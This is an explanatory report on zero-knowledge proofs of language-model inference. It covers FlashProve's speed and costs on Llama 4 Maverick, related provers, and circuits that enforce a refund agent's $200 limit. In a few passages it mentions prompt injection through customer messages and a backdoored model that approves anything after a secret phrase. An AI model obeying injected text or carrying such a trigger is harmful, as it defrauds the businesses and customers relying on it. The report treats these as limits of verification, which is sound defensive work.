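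Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers have 128 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Each token also goes through one expert that all tokens share. As a result, a token uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. FlashProve records and proves only the experts that ran, so its work grows with the number of parameters used rather than the total. It also has to prove that the router chose correctly, since otherwise a provider could send tokens to whichever expert it preferred. The proof hides which experts ran.

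A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so its proving time would not be reduced in this way. If proving time scaled in proportion to active parameters, a dense model of Maverick's total size would take about 24 times as long to prove.

At four bits per weight, Maverick takes up about 232 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's ordinary memory, loads one segment at a time onto the GPU, and then frees the space for the next. The host needs about 290 gigabytes of memory, only slightly more than the 260 gigabytes DeepProve needed for the same number of tokens in Xia and colleagues' tests, although Maverick has some 1,500 times as many parameters as the model in those tests.

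FlashProve can prove up to 64 requests in one batch. The requests in a batch share the queries that check the commitment to the weights, and the GPU works on parts of several proofs at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives speeds for three batch sizes, and the times below are calculated from them.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
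|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111 | 221–226 seconds | about 9.3 seconds |
| 64 | 123 | about 530 seconds | about 8.3 seconds |

These times are consistent with about 50 seconds per batch plus another seven or eight per request. Moving the weights through the GPU probably takes up a large part of the 50 seconds. With one request of 1,024 tokens, each expert in a layer handles eight tokens on average, and with 24 requests it handles 192, so the prover gets much more use out of each expert it loads.

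Larger batches would speed up the prover only a little more. Even with no fixed overhead, the seven or eight seconds per request would limit it to about 140 tokens per second. A batch of 64 also doesn't run reliably on a card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Further gains will have to come from reducing the work done for each request.

### How many tokens one proof covers

In Anthropic's main test, each proof checks only the first output token after the prompt. It shows that the committed model scored this token higher than any other. The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, and in that test almost all of them belong to the prompt.

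One proof can cover a whole reply, as long as the prompt and reply together fit into 1,024 tokens, so a 500-token reply doesn't need 500 proofs. 孙 describes a further test in which Anthropic's team had the prover check every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in proving time.

This is expected with the single-pass method, because the pass already produces scores at every position and the only added step is comparing each reply token with the other candidate tokens.

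The prover checked about 39.1 reply tokens per second in this test. If it processed about 110 tokens per second overall, roughly 360 of every 1,024 must have belonged to the reply. The reply rate is fairer to compare with a model's writing speed, while the overall rate better measures how much text the prover can process.

### Which figures can be compared

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per request | Proving time | Tokens per second | Proof size | Checking time |
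|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2,048 | Under 15 minutes | Over 2 | Under 200 kB | A few seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | One DGX Spark | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | 0.02 | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve, single request | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 1,024 | About 58 seconds | 17 | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 1,024 | About 223 seconds for all 24 | 110 | 18.78 MB each | 17 seconds each |

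VerInf and FlashProve proved inference for the same model on texts of nearly the same length. FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, and proof size does not depend on the GPU used. FlashProve's proof can also be checked about 3,700 times as fast. This comparison is fairly safe because both systems check proofs on a CPU, VerInf with 20 cores and FlashProve with 24 threads.

Proving speed is harder to judge. With batching, FlashProve is about 5,600 times as fast as VerInf, close to the 5,500-fold gain over earlier methods that 杨 reports. But VerInf's figure comes from a single sequence, and against FlashProve's own single-request time, the gap falls to about 900 times. Hardware accounts for some of that, since a DGX Spark can read its memory at only about a twelfth of the speed of an H100. Adjusting for that twelvefold difference would still leave FlashProve about 75 times as fast.

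zkLLM used a different model, so a raw comparison of tokens per second would mislead. Multiplying speed by active parameters gives a rough common measure. By that measure FlashProve, with batching, does about sixty times as much work per second as zkLLM did. The H100 is perhaps two or three times as fast as the A100, which leaves a factor of twenty or more for better methods and for batching.

The same calculation makes Attestable's figure look plausible. If all 31 billion parameters of Gemma 4 31B are active, 53 tokens per second is about 1,640 billion parameter-tokens per second, compared with about 1,870 billion for FlashProve. Two teams working separately could well have reached similar speeds on the same GPU. But this comparison is weaker evidence than a proof that others can check, and it ignores attention, which accounts for more of the computation in a 16,000-token window.

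The overheads of *Sable* and FlashProve do not show which prover is faster, because they have different baselines and *Sable* works without zero knowledge. *Sable* compares proving with running its own integer model and reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary software.

### What FlashProve's overhead measures

Anthropic's team compared proving with ordinary inference in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. They ran Maverick in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s and counted each second of running as eight GPU-seconds. Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same requests in vLLM. At the heaviest load they tested, where vLLM is more efficient, the ratio was about 94.

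Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes this as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. More exactly, the team compared proving with prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt. Prefill is the efficient part of serving because the GPU processes many tokens at once. The ratios imply that vLLM processed about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU.

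Writing a reply uses the GPU less efficiently because the model has to produce the tokens in order, whereas the prover processes the finished reply in one pass. The overhead for a whole exchange, including writing the reply, should therefore be lower than 72, and it should fall further as replies get longer. Anthropic's measurements don't show by how much.

The overhead matters most to anyone who wants proof of everything a data centre does. 孙 mentions one such proposal, in which regulators would require firms to use certain hardware for inference instead of training stronger models, and firms would prove how much inference they had done. At the measured ratio, one GPU reading prompts all day would need more than 70 others running all day to prove its work. A regulator could therefore require proofs for only a small share of the traffic. The proofs also would not show whether the firm was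 training a model on other machines.

### What a proof costs

With 24 requests in a batch, each proof takes 223 ÷ 24, or about 9.3, seconds on one H100. Rental prices for that GPU vary. At an assumed $3 an hour, a proof costs

9.3 ÷ 3,600 × $3 ≈ $0.0077,

or about three-quarters of a cent. At $2 an hour it would be half a cent, and at $5 about 1.3 cents. Had each output token needed its own proof, a 500-token reply would have cost nearly $4.

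A service that wanted to prove a million requests a day would need about 108 H100s running around the clock, at a cost of about $7,700 a day. Two smaller costs come on top:

- **Traffic.** A million proofs add up to 18.8 terabytes a day. If the provider paid nine cents a gigabyte to send them, each proof would cost another 0.17 cents. It could avoid most of this by storing the proofs for a while and sending only those that customers request.
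- **Checking.** A proof takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 threads and about 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec. Extra threads barely help, so someone with many proofs should give each its own thread. Checking a million a day would keep about 240 threads busy.

Suppose the refund agent calls the model once to look up the order and once more to decide on a $140 refund. If both calls fit into the window, two proofs cost about a cent and a half, which is very little compared with the refund. *VET Your Agent* ruled out such proofs in 2025 because large-scale inference took too much computation. That objection no longer applies to a short exchange about money. It still partly applies to a free chatbot, because reading 1,024 tokens at vLLM's speed costs only about a hundredth of a cent, far less than a proof.

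Proving a larger model's inference would cost more. If the cost grew in proportion to active parameters, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 55 seconds of GPU time per request, or under five cents. The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot work out what proving them would cost.

### Waiting for the proof

In FlashProve, the provider sends each reply immediately, and separate hardware generates the proof later from a stored record. This doesn't slow the chat, but a customer may act on a tampered reply before the proof is ready. A failed check also can't undo the leak if an attacker has used the reply to smuggle out confidential data.

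The refund agent could hold the payment until the check succeeds. In a batch of 24 requests, the proof would take about 223 seconds and the check 17, or about four minutes in total. Proving the request alone would cut the wait to about 75 seconds, but would raise the GPU time per request from 9.3 to 58 seconds and the cost to about five cents. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't mind either delay. An agent that makes thirty tool calls in a row would be much harder to run if each call had to wait for the proof of the previous one.

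A small service that gets one request a minute would face another delay, because it would need 24 minutes to fill a batch. It would have to either wait or pay more for smaller batches.

### The 1,024-token window

A window of 1,024 tokens is too short for much of what people now do with language models. A company's hidden instructions alone can fill it. Agents also add tool replies to their prompts, which grow with each step.

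孙 relays an idea from Anthropic that shows the difficulty. Before releasing software, a firm might prove that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in a patch and had found none. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove a million tokens in about two and a half hours, for less than $8. If only the tokens the model wrote counted, the rate would be 39.1 per second, and the proof would take about seven hours and cost about $21. A software firm could easily afford either. But the million tokens would have to come from nearly a thousand separate sessions, each limited to 1,024 tokens of code and reasoning. Many serious bugs involve code spread over several files, and this kind of search would miss most of them.

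Other provers have handled longer sequences than FlashProve. *Sable* has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens, and Attestable reported a window of about the same length. Attention takes a growing share of the work as texts get longer, so FlashProve should take more time per token in a longer window, and multiplying its current time per token by the length would underestimate the total. Anthropic presents the work as intermediate progress, and the short window is the clearest reason to agree.

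### The model that the proof identifies

Anthropic's team proved inference for a modified version of Meta's Maverick. They took a public version that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight and converted it to run in whole numbers. A proof shows that a reply came from this integer model, not from Maverick as Meta released it, so a customer who cares about quality should ask for the integer model's test results rather than rely on scores for the original.

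The strict check also allows only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the top-scoring token. Most chat services pick tokens with some randomness, so an honest reply would usually fail the check somewhere. A provider who wants strict proofs therefore has to change both the arithmetic and how the model selects tokens.

### Trusting the code

A proof can be trusted only if the verifier, the program that checks it, is correct. FlashProve has two verifiers, one in C++ for daily use and a much slower one in Lean. The team also used Lean to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol. Pogorelec reports a further theorem that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

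Agreement on test proofs is good evidence that the C++ and Lean programs are equivalent, but a dishonest prover would look for a malformed proof that the C++ program accepts and the Lean program rejects. When the stakes are high, a client can run both. The Lean program is slow, but that is acceptable in a lawsuit or an audit, and its result doesn't depend on trusting the C++ code.

The team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may differ. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person has to read the theorem and decide whether it describes the right protocol and the right model. The developers supply an interactive visualiser to help with this. 杨 counts nearly 400 megabytes of Lean, about 95% of the repository, along with a 114-page paper on the protocol. Most of this material is proof steps, which Lean checks by itself, but people need to read the definitions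 and the final statements.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the writing, coding and testing. According to Constantin, the team turned to machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit. This division of labour makes sense for soundness, because it doesn't matter who wrote a proof if Lean accepts it.

The prover has no formal guarantee. This matters little to the customer, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement. At worst, an honest provider will fail to produce a valid proof. The risk is greater for the provider, because zero knowledge depends on the prover adding the right random values in the right places, and a mistake could leak information about the weights through proofs that still verify. A company whose weights are worth billions of dollars would want a thorough audit of the prover's code before sending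 out any proofs.

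## The steps around the forward pass, and what an inference proof leaves open

A proof of a forward pass covers the model's arithmetic on a list of token IDs. A provider can still cheat by altering the prompt, the choice of tokens or the point where the reply stops, so the statement being proved has to specify these as well as the model.

In *Sable*, the statement has five parts: the commitment to the weights, the decoding policy, the prompt, the reply, and a nonce, which is a random 256-bit number the client picks for each request. The decoding policy consists of the temperature (which sets how random the token choice is), the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply.

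### Prompt assembly and hidden instructions

*Sable* requires the client to see the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider put before the customer's message. If the provider adds hidden instructions, the proof is of a different statement from the one the client checks, and the client rejects it. But a retailer may have good reason to hide its instructions, for instance if they list the signs of fraud the agent should look for.

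Song lets the provider commit to hidden instructions and prove that it built the prompt from them by fixed rules. The provider pads the instructions to a standard length so that the proof doesn't reveal their length. When the retailer rewrites the instructions, the provider makes a new commitment to this small part and keeps its existing commitment to the weights.

The assembly rules also give each piece of the prompt a type, such as customer text, tool reply or control. Only control pieces can produce the special tokens that mark the boundaries between speakers' turns. If a customer types such a marker, it becomes ordinary text tokens. These rules don't stop a model from obeying an instruction written as a plain sentence in a customer's message, which is how most prompt injection works.

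In a longer conversation, the provider could quietly drop earlier messages to save money. Song prevents this with a chain of fingerprints. Each turn's fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint, the new message, the reply and any hidden reasoning that the provider carries forward. If the customer said in her first message that the item arrived broken, the provider can't prove the third turn without that message. The client has to keep the latest fingerprint, or the provider could go back to an older state of the conversation.

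A commitment shows that the hidden instructions stayed the same, but not that they are fair. An instruction to "refuse the first request and pay only those who ask again" would pass every check. To check fairness, someone customers trust would have to read the instructions and confirm that they match the commitment.

### Tokenisation

The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. "Refund" might be one token or the pair "ref" and "und", and the model may respond differently to each. The statement therefore has to fix either the tokens or the tokeniser.

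Tokenisation doesn't need a proof when the tokeniser is public and the prompt is visible. *Sable* takes the token sequence as fixed. The client runs the tokeniser itself and compares the result with the sequence in the proof, which takes a fraction of a second on a laptop. zkAgent's proof also starts after tokenisation, at the lookup that turns token numbers into vectors.

But the client can't tokenise hidden instructions, because it can't see them. Song therefore has the provider commit to the tokeniser and prove that it tokenised each piece of the prompt separately, so no token can span the boundary between the hidden instructions and the customer's message.

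### Choosing each token

For greedy decoding, the prover must show that no other token scored higher than the chosen one. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each output token needs about that many comparisons. *Sable* breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered token.

When token choice is partly random, a provider that supplied the random numbers could try many sets until it got a reply it liked. *Sable* instead derives the numbers from a seed, a hash of the client's nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the policy. The provider doesn't know the nonce until the request arrives. Choosing a token then takes four steps.

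1. The top-scoring token gets a weight of 4,096, and every other token gets a whole-number weight that falls exponentially with the gap in score.
2. The prover adds up the weights.
3. A hash of the seed and the token's position in the reply gives a fraction between 0 and 1, which the prover multiplies by the total.
4. The weights, laid end to end in vocabulary order, divide the total into stretches. The model must write the token whose stretch contains the result.

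Suppose the weights are 4,096 for "approve", 2,048 for "decline" and 1,024 for "escalate", and the fraction is 0.7. The weights total 7,168, and 0.7 of that, rounded down, is 5,017. "Approve" covers 0 to 4,095 and "decline" covers 4,096 to 6,143, so 5,017 means the agent must decline, and the provider cannot prove any other choice. Rounding gives a weight of zero to tokens less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one, so the model can never output them.

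The provider can still refuse to answer until it receives a nonce that produces the reply it wants. If each nonce has a 10% chance of producing that reply, this takes ten requests on average. *Sable* suggests that clients count refusals, or send the nonce only once the provider is bound to answer.

A public seed suits a model with public weights, but with a closed model, anyone who knows the random number behind a token learns a little about the model's scores. Song therefore combines a secret key, which the provider commits to in advance, with a nonce from each side. Song's system doesn't prevent the provider from trying several nonces of its own.

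It also proves much less of the computation than *Sable* does. The model runs in ordinary floating point, and the provider commits to a record of the run. The proof then covers a random sample of the computation and of the output tokens, and allows for rounding errors. If the provider used a cheaper model throughout, nearly every sample would reveal the substitution.

A single altered token is much harder to catch. By default, the proof checks 105 randomly drawn output tokens, possibly with repeats. If the provider changes one token in a 500-token reply, the sample misses it about 81% of the time, and if the sample includes it, the provider can start the proof again. The default rule also allows violations in just under half of the output tokens. Lowering that threshold to a tenth for both the tokens and the computation would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

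Song leaves small tampering out of scope because a provider who has already paid for the full computation saves nothing by it. That is reasonable if the customer is worried about the provider substituting a cheaper model. But a refund agent needs a proof that checks every token, because a dishonest retailer would save $140 by changing one token from "approve" to "decline".

Song checks every token of structured output, such as a tool call in JSON, against the required format. This rules out a malformed refund request, but not a correctly formatted request for the wrong amount, such as $940 instead of $140.

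### Where a reply ends and how long it can be

A proof that only covers token choice can't show that a reply is complete. If a provider cut off "We will refund you once the item arrives" after "you", the reply would lose its condition, but the proof would still verify because every remaining token is correct. *Sable* adds a stopping rule that requires the reply to end at the first stop token or at the maximum length. According to *Sable*, FlashProve has no such rule and accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. Song's first implementation covers stop tokens and length limits, but excludes requests where the user specifies other text that should end the reply.

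Longer sequences take more work per token to prove. *Sable* proves four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds and one sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, which is 57% longer for the same number of tokens.

noze points out that Attestable's limit of about 16,000 tokens is a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can read. To estimate what the full window would take, one can start from *Sable*'s figures. Attention is about half the work at 16,384 tokens. If that half grows with the square of the length and the rest grows in proportion, a text sixteen times as long would take about 136 times as long to prove, or some 15 hours on one GPU. Proofs of whole books or large code bases will probably need models with cheaper attention as well as faster provers.

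### Proving an agent's whole transcript at once

An agent calls its model many times, and each call processes the whole transcript so far. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 tokens and makes 30 calls, each of which adds 200 tokens of model output and tool replies. Proving each call separately would cover about 123,000 token positions, although the finished transcript has only 7,000.

Wang and colleagues designed zkAgent to prove such a transcript in one pass. They point out that earlier systems proved only the transformer computation of a single inference and did not cover the steps before and after that computation, long generated text, or tool replies.

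One pass is enough, as with a single reply, because each position depends only on earlier ones. The causal mask ensures this by giving every later token a weight of zero in attention, so the scores after the 340th token are the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens.

Take a refund transcript of 500 tokens:

| Part of the transcript | Tokens | What the proof must show |
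|---|---|---|
| Instructions and customer's message | 300 | They match the prompt in the statement |
| Model's request to look up the order | 40 | Each token follows from the scores before it |
| Tool's reply | 100 | It came from the tool |
| Model's request to pay $140 | 60 | Each token follows from the scores before it |

The statement has to mark which part each token belongs to. Otherwise, the provider could invent an order record and present it as the tool's reply, or write the payment request and pass it off as the model's.

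The numbers inside the network must not depend on later text either, and a poor choice of quantisation scale would break this. Suppose the prover picks one scale for the whole transcript so that the largest value becomes 127. If the largest value so far is 3, a value of 1.2 becomes 51. If a later token then produces a value of 300, the same 1.2 becomes 1. The single pass would then give different scores from the ones the model used when it generated the text.

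Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting the scales from the weights alone. They describe their scheme as unconditionally complete, meaning an honest provider can always produce a proof. *Sable* gives each token its own scale, which also keeps later text from affecting earlier scores. It does not guarantee a proof, because even an honest run must abort if a value leaves its allowed range. None of its three models aborted on 296,960 tokens of Wikipedia text.

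zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token to prove a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, or about 205 seconds in all. Wang and colleagues report that this is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which would need about 44 hours. Most of the gain comes from making one proof for the whole transcript instead of one per token. Checking the proof takes 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT's proofs.

zkAgent also proved a real coding-assistant run in 99.74 seconds, and the proof took 0.28 seconds to check. The paper's abstract doesn't name the model or give the length of the transcript, so the time is weak evidence of how long other coding-assistant runs would take to prove. At zkAgent's speed on GPT-2, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and FlashProve proves about 44 times as many tokens per second for a model that uses over a hundred times as many parameters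 per token. zkAgent's lasting contribution is probably its method, which a faster prover could adopt.

The method needs a transcript that only grows. Many agents summarise or delete old messages when their context window fills up, and some discard the model's reasoning between calls. The next call then starts from a different text and needs a separate pass. The provider also can't prove the whole transcript until the agent has finished, by which time the refund has gone out. To hold the payment until there is a proof, the provider would have to prove the transcript up to the payment request.

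### True answers, safe models and familiar names

Even if a provider can prove every step from the typed message to the final word, the proof will still verify when the model tells a customer she has 60 days to return an item and the policy allows 30. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* treats correct computation and well-grounded claims as separate problems. A better prover would not help with the second problem. In this example, catching the error requires checking the answer against the retailer's policy.

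An inference proof also doesn't show that a model is safe. A model might behave well until a message contains a secret phrase, and then approve anything. If that behaviour is in the committed weights, the provider can prove the bad approvals as easily as the good ones. Song therefore says verifiable inference cannot address backdoors, or a model that cuts its own reasoning short.

Customers may also misunderstand which model the commitment identifies. If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them, convert them with the published program and recompute the commitment. *Sable* relies on this, and also publishes a fingerprint of the lookup tables and other constants. The client must not take that fingerprint from the provider, because a provider who chose the tables could change what the model computes.

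Nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation for a closed model. The commitment shows that today's model is the same as yesterday's, but outsiders have only the company's word for which model it is. Gong and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a provider can produce a valid proof about hidden weights without running a substantial model.

### Evaluating the committed model

Customers usually care more about how well a model does the job than about its size, so a provider can answer these doubts by proving test results for the same committed model that its inference proofs use.

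*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early way to check which model a customer is using. The provider runs the model on a test set and publishes a proof for each answer, along with a hash of the weights. A customer who later doubts a reply can ask for a proof of that reply and compare its weight hash with the published one. If the hashes match, the reply came from the model that was tested.

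Publishing every answer lets outsiders compute their own scores. They might find, for example, that a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy does much worse on some groups. But competitors could use the same answers to train a copy. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which a further proof checks all the individual proofs and reveals only the final score. This protects the provider, but outsiders can no longer look for problems that the score doesn't show.

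Their system could handle only small language models and needed a separate proof for every generated token. To avoid delays, they proposed that the provider answer at once and prove the answer later, as FlashProve now does, or only if someone challenges it. Delaying the proof also addresses an objection in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, which dismisses zkAgent for personal assistants because these assistants have to respond in under a second.

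A fixed test set is also weak because a provider that has seen the questions can train the model on them before committing. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this through the order of events.

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and what result would be acceptable.
2. The company fixes the circuit for that measurement and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them over.
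4. The company runs the committed model on them and proves the result.

By the third step, the model can no longer be changed. The auditor might measure how well the model predicts new text, how it answers labelled questions, or how its results differ between two groups of people. The auditor can also use a single passage to test for memorised training data, because a model tends to predict memorised text unusually well. To check safety, the auditor can measure how strongly the model favours refusing harmful requests.

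The work of proving doesn't depend on how long the company trained the model, because the proof covers only the finished weights. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, at 512 tokens. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They benchmarked the network's main operations separately, so a complete audit could take longer.

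FlashProve's speed suggests that a company could already afford a large audit of every release. MMLU, the broad exam mentioned earlier, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and each needs only one output token. If every question fits into FlashProve's window, proving all the answers at 9.3 seconds each would take one H100 about 36 hours and cost about $109 at $3 an hour.

Customers must trust the auditor. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure, but an auditor who leaked the questions early would undo the protection. The company also sees the questions during the test, so testing the next version of the model requires new ones.

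The result also applies only to what the company committed to. If the auditor tests the bare model and the retailer then adds instructions to be stingy, the weights still match the commitment, but the agent no longer behaves as it did in the test. It would be safer to test the model under a commitment like Song's, which also covers the hidden instructions and the sampling rule.

Even a well-run test leaves some risk. If an auditor tries 1,000 refund conversations and finds no wrongly approved payment, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service handling a million requests a day, that would mean 3,000 bad approvals daily. Fraudsters will succeed more often than average because they search for messages that work and reuse them. A $200 limit in ordinary code caps how much they can get from each message, including those no auditor tried.

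## Proving that an explicit rule was followed

The refund agent may pay at most $200, and only to a verified customer. Ordinary code can compare the refund with the limit in less than a microsecond, but proving the result to an outsider takes more work. The retailer has to turn the policy into equations, tie them to a particular refund, and fix the policy beforehand so that it can't choose a limit to suit each payment.

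### From a written policy to a provable statement

The retailer goes through five steps.

1. It lists the fields of a proposed action, such as the tool, the order number, the customer number and the amount.
2. It writes the rule as a predicate over those fields and any private data. Here the predicate is "the amount is at most the limit, and the customer's status is verified".
3. It compiles the predicate into an arithmetic circuit, or writes it as a program for a zkVM.
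4. It publishes a commitment to the policy.
5. For each action, it runs the predicate and outputs "allow" or "deny", with a proof that the committed policy gives this answer.

The first step is easy to get wrong. If the circuit reads 18,000 as cents and the payment system reads it as dollars, a valid proof for a $180 refund would release $18,000. Every program has to write and read the fields in the same format.

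*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) sets out what the public statement should contain: the agent's identity, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, the policy version, a nonce and a time. Each item stops someone from reusing a proof where it doesn't belong. Without the hash of the request, for instance, someone could use a proof made for a $20 refund to release $5,000.

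The retailer can commit to its policy as data or as code. If only the limit changes, the retailer can commit to that number and keep using the same circuit. With a zkVM, it can commit to the whole program, because the verifier checks each proof against a fingerprint of the machine code. This suits a policy with dozens of clauses and monthly revisions.

### The $200 limit as equations

Take a refund of $180. The prover has to show that 180 is no more than 200, but numbers in a finite field wrap around, so the circuit can't compare them directly. It subtracts instead. If the refund is within the limit, 200 − 180 = 20 is a small number, which the prover can write with 32 binary digits. The prover supplies the digits b₀ to b₃₁, and the circuit checks that

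- bᵢ × (1 − bᵢ) = 0 for every digit, which is true only of 0 and 1;
- b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³¹b₃₁ = 200 − amount.

For $180, b₂ and b₄ are 1 and the other digits are 0, since 4 + 16 = 20. There are 32 constraints of the first kind and one of the second, or 33 in all. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023) gives the same count, one more than the number of digits.

For a $250 refund the difference is −50. A finite field has no negative numbers, so −50 becomes p − 50, where p is the field's prime. In Circom, a common language for writing circuits, p normally has 77 digits, and RareSkills' *Circom language tutorial with circomlib walkthrough* shows −1 printed in full as p − 1. Thirty-two binary digits can only express numbers up to 4,294,967,295, so no choice of digits satisfies the second equation. An honest prover therefore can't produce a proof, and the proof system's soundness prevents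 forgery.

The circuit also needs the same check on the amount. Otherwise someone could enter −100, which the field stores as p − 100. The difference would be 300, which fits in 32 binary digits, so the circuit would accept it. Payment software that kept only the lowest 32 binary digits of p − 100 would read it as a refund of about $4 billion. Zokyo's *Arithmetic Over/Under Flows*, a tutorial for circuit auditors, describes the same attack on an account withdrawal.

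With both checks in place, the rule is sound. The amount and the difference are each below 2³², so their sum is below 2³³ and can't wrap around. They must therefore add up to 200 in ordinary arithmetic, so neither can exceed 200.

The number of digits has to suit the size of the field. *Sable*'s field has about 2.1 billion elements, and every one fits into 32 binary digits, so this circuit would approve any refund. A designer using that field could use 20 digits, which is enough for refunds of up to $10,485.75, counted in cents.

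Another common mistake is to compute the right answer without making the circuit enforce it. The security firm zkSecurity warns that Circom doesn't automatically constrain a component's output, and that people often miss this when they use comparisons. A circuit might compute that a $250 refund is over the limit but accept it anyway, because no constraint requires the refund to be within the limit. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) accordingly limits what a certificate proves to the compiled claim. The certificate doesn't show that the compiler was free of bugs or that the policy was wise.

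### Adding the policy and the customer's status

So far, the circuit contains the retailer's $200 limit. If the retailer wants to keep its limit secret, so that fraudsters don't learn to ask for amounts just under it, the retailer can publish a hash commitment to the limit and prove that each decision used the committed number.

The number of constraints depends heavily on the hash function. SHA-256, the usual choice in business software, takes about 24,000 constraints for a short input, according to Dax the Dev in *Poseidon, by hand and by code*. Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, takes about 250. The formula in *Arion* (2023) gives 243 for hashing two numbers with the usual settings.

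To make the customer's status provable, the retailer can hash each customer number with its status, then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publish that hash. With about a million customers, there are 20 levels of pairs. The prover starts from this customer's entry and recomputes the 20 hashes leading to the published one, without revealing which entry it started from.

| Check | Constraints |
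|---|---|
| The amount fits into 32 digits | 33 |
| The limit minus the amount fits into 32 digits | 33 |
| The limit matches the published policy (one hash) | 243 |
| The customer is on the published list as verified (21 hashes, plus choosing left or right at each level) | 5,143 |
| **Total** | **5,452** |

Hashing accounts for 98% of the total. With SHA-256, the same 22 hashes would take about 528,000 constraints, so a retailer whose records already use it would need much more computation to prove anything about them.

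Researchers have built circuits of similar size for similar rules. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold check on a blockchain payment that needed 68 constraints. A circuit that checked a commitment, a range and a signature had 8,757 constraints, and one that showed an account was absent from a blacklist had 10,923. The proofs took about 1 to 1.4 seconds.

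By comparison, multiplying one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by the vector for a single token takes 16.8 million multiplications, about 3,000 times the number of constraints in the whole refund rule. Freivalds' check doesn't reduce the number of multiplications for a single token.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes the same comparison for a rule about text. Its circuit checks that an agent's output agrees closely enough, character by character, with the output of a second run. This check takes 19,238 constraints for 1,000 characters, compared with about 10 billion for the model that generated them.

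### Proving a refusal

In the circuit above, a proof exists only when the rule allows the refund. A customer who gets a refusal might want evidence too, since a retailer could refuse for other reasons and blame the limit.

The circuit can instead compute the answer as a single binary digit and publish it. RareSkills' *Indicate Then Constrain* describes a method that adds 2³² to the difference and reads the 33rd binary digit. For $180 the sum is 2³² + 20, so the digit is 1. For $250 it is 2³² − 50, so the digit is 0. This takes about one more constraint than the original comparison, and the customer receives a proof that the published policy refuses $250. The status check must be handled the same way if it might be the reason for refusing.

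### Rules about earlier actions

Suppose the retailer also limits the agent to $1,000 in refunds a day. A single request doesn't show how much the agent has already refunded that day, so the proof needs a trustworthy record of the total. The parties can keep that record as a commitment that they update with each refund.

1. The verifier holds a commitment to the total so far, say $700.
2. For a $180 refund, the prover shows that the committed total plus 180 is at most 1,000, and that a new commitment contains the new total, $880.
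3. The verifier accepts the proof and replaces the old commitment with the new one.

A second refund of $180 would bring the total to $1,060, so no proof exists for it. The two hashes and one comparison add about 520 constraints.

The third step prevents the retailer from reusing an old total. If the verifier didn't store the latest commitment, the retailer could start every proof from $700, and every refund would pass. The verifier has to store it however good the proof system is. Two refunds also can't go through at the same moment, because both proofs would start from the same total. Once the verifier accepts one, the prover has to redo the other from the new total. A busy retailer could give each customer or region its own total and budget to reduce these conflicts.

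The same method works for other rules that depend on past actions. For a limit of five refunds an hour, the commitment holds a counter and the time the hour began, and the verifier supplies the current time from its own clock. For a required sequence of steps, the commitment holds a number that starts at 0, becomes 1 after the agent has looked up the order, and becomes 2 after it has verified the customer. The circuit allows a payment only when the number is 2.

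Detecting a reused proof also depends on knowing what was accepted before. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave this to the gateway, which keeps a list of the nonces it has already accepted. The nonce is part of the proved statement, so nobody can attach a new one to an old proof.

All of this covers only the refunds the verifier hears about. A payment made through some other channel never reaches the total.

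### Which rules fit

A rule fits when somebody can write it as exact conditions on known data.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the proof checks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Refund at most $200 | The difference fits into a fixed number of digits |
| Allowlist | Pay only to an approved account | The account is in a committed list |
| Permission | Only a supervisor's agent may cancel an order | A signed role permits the action |
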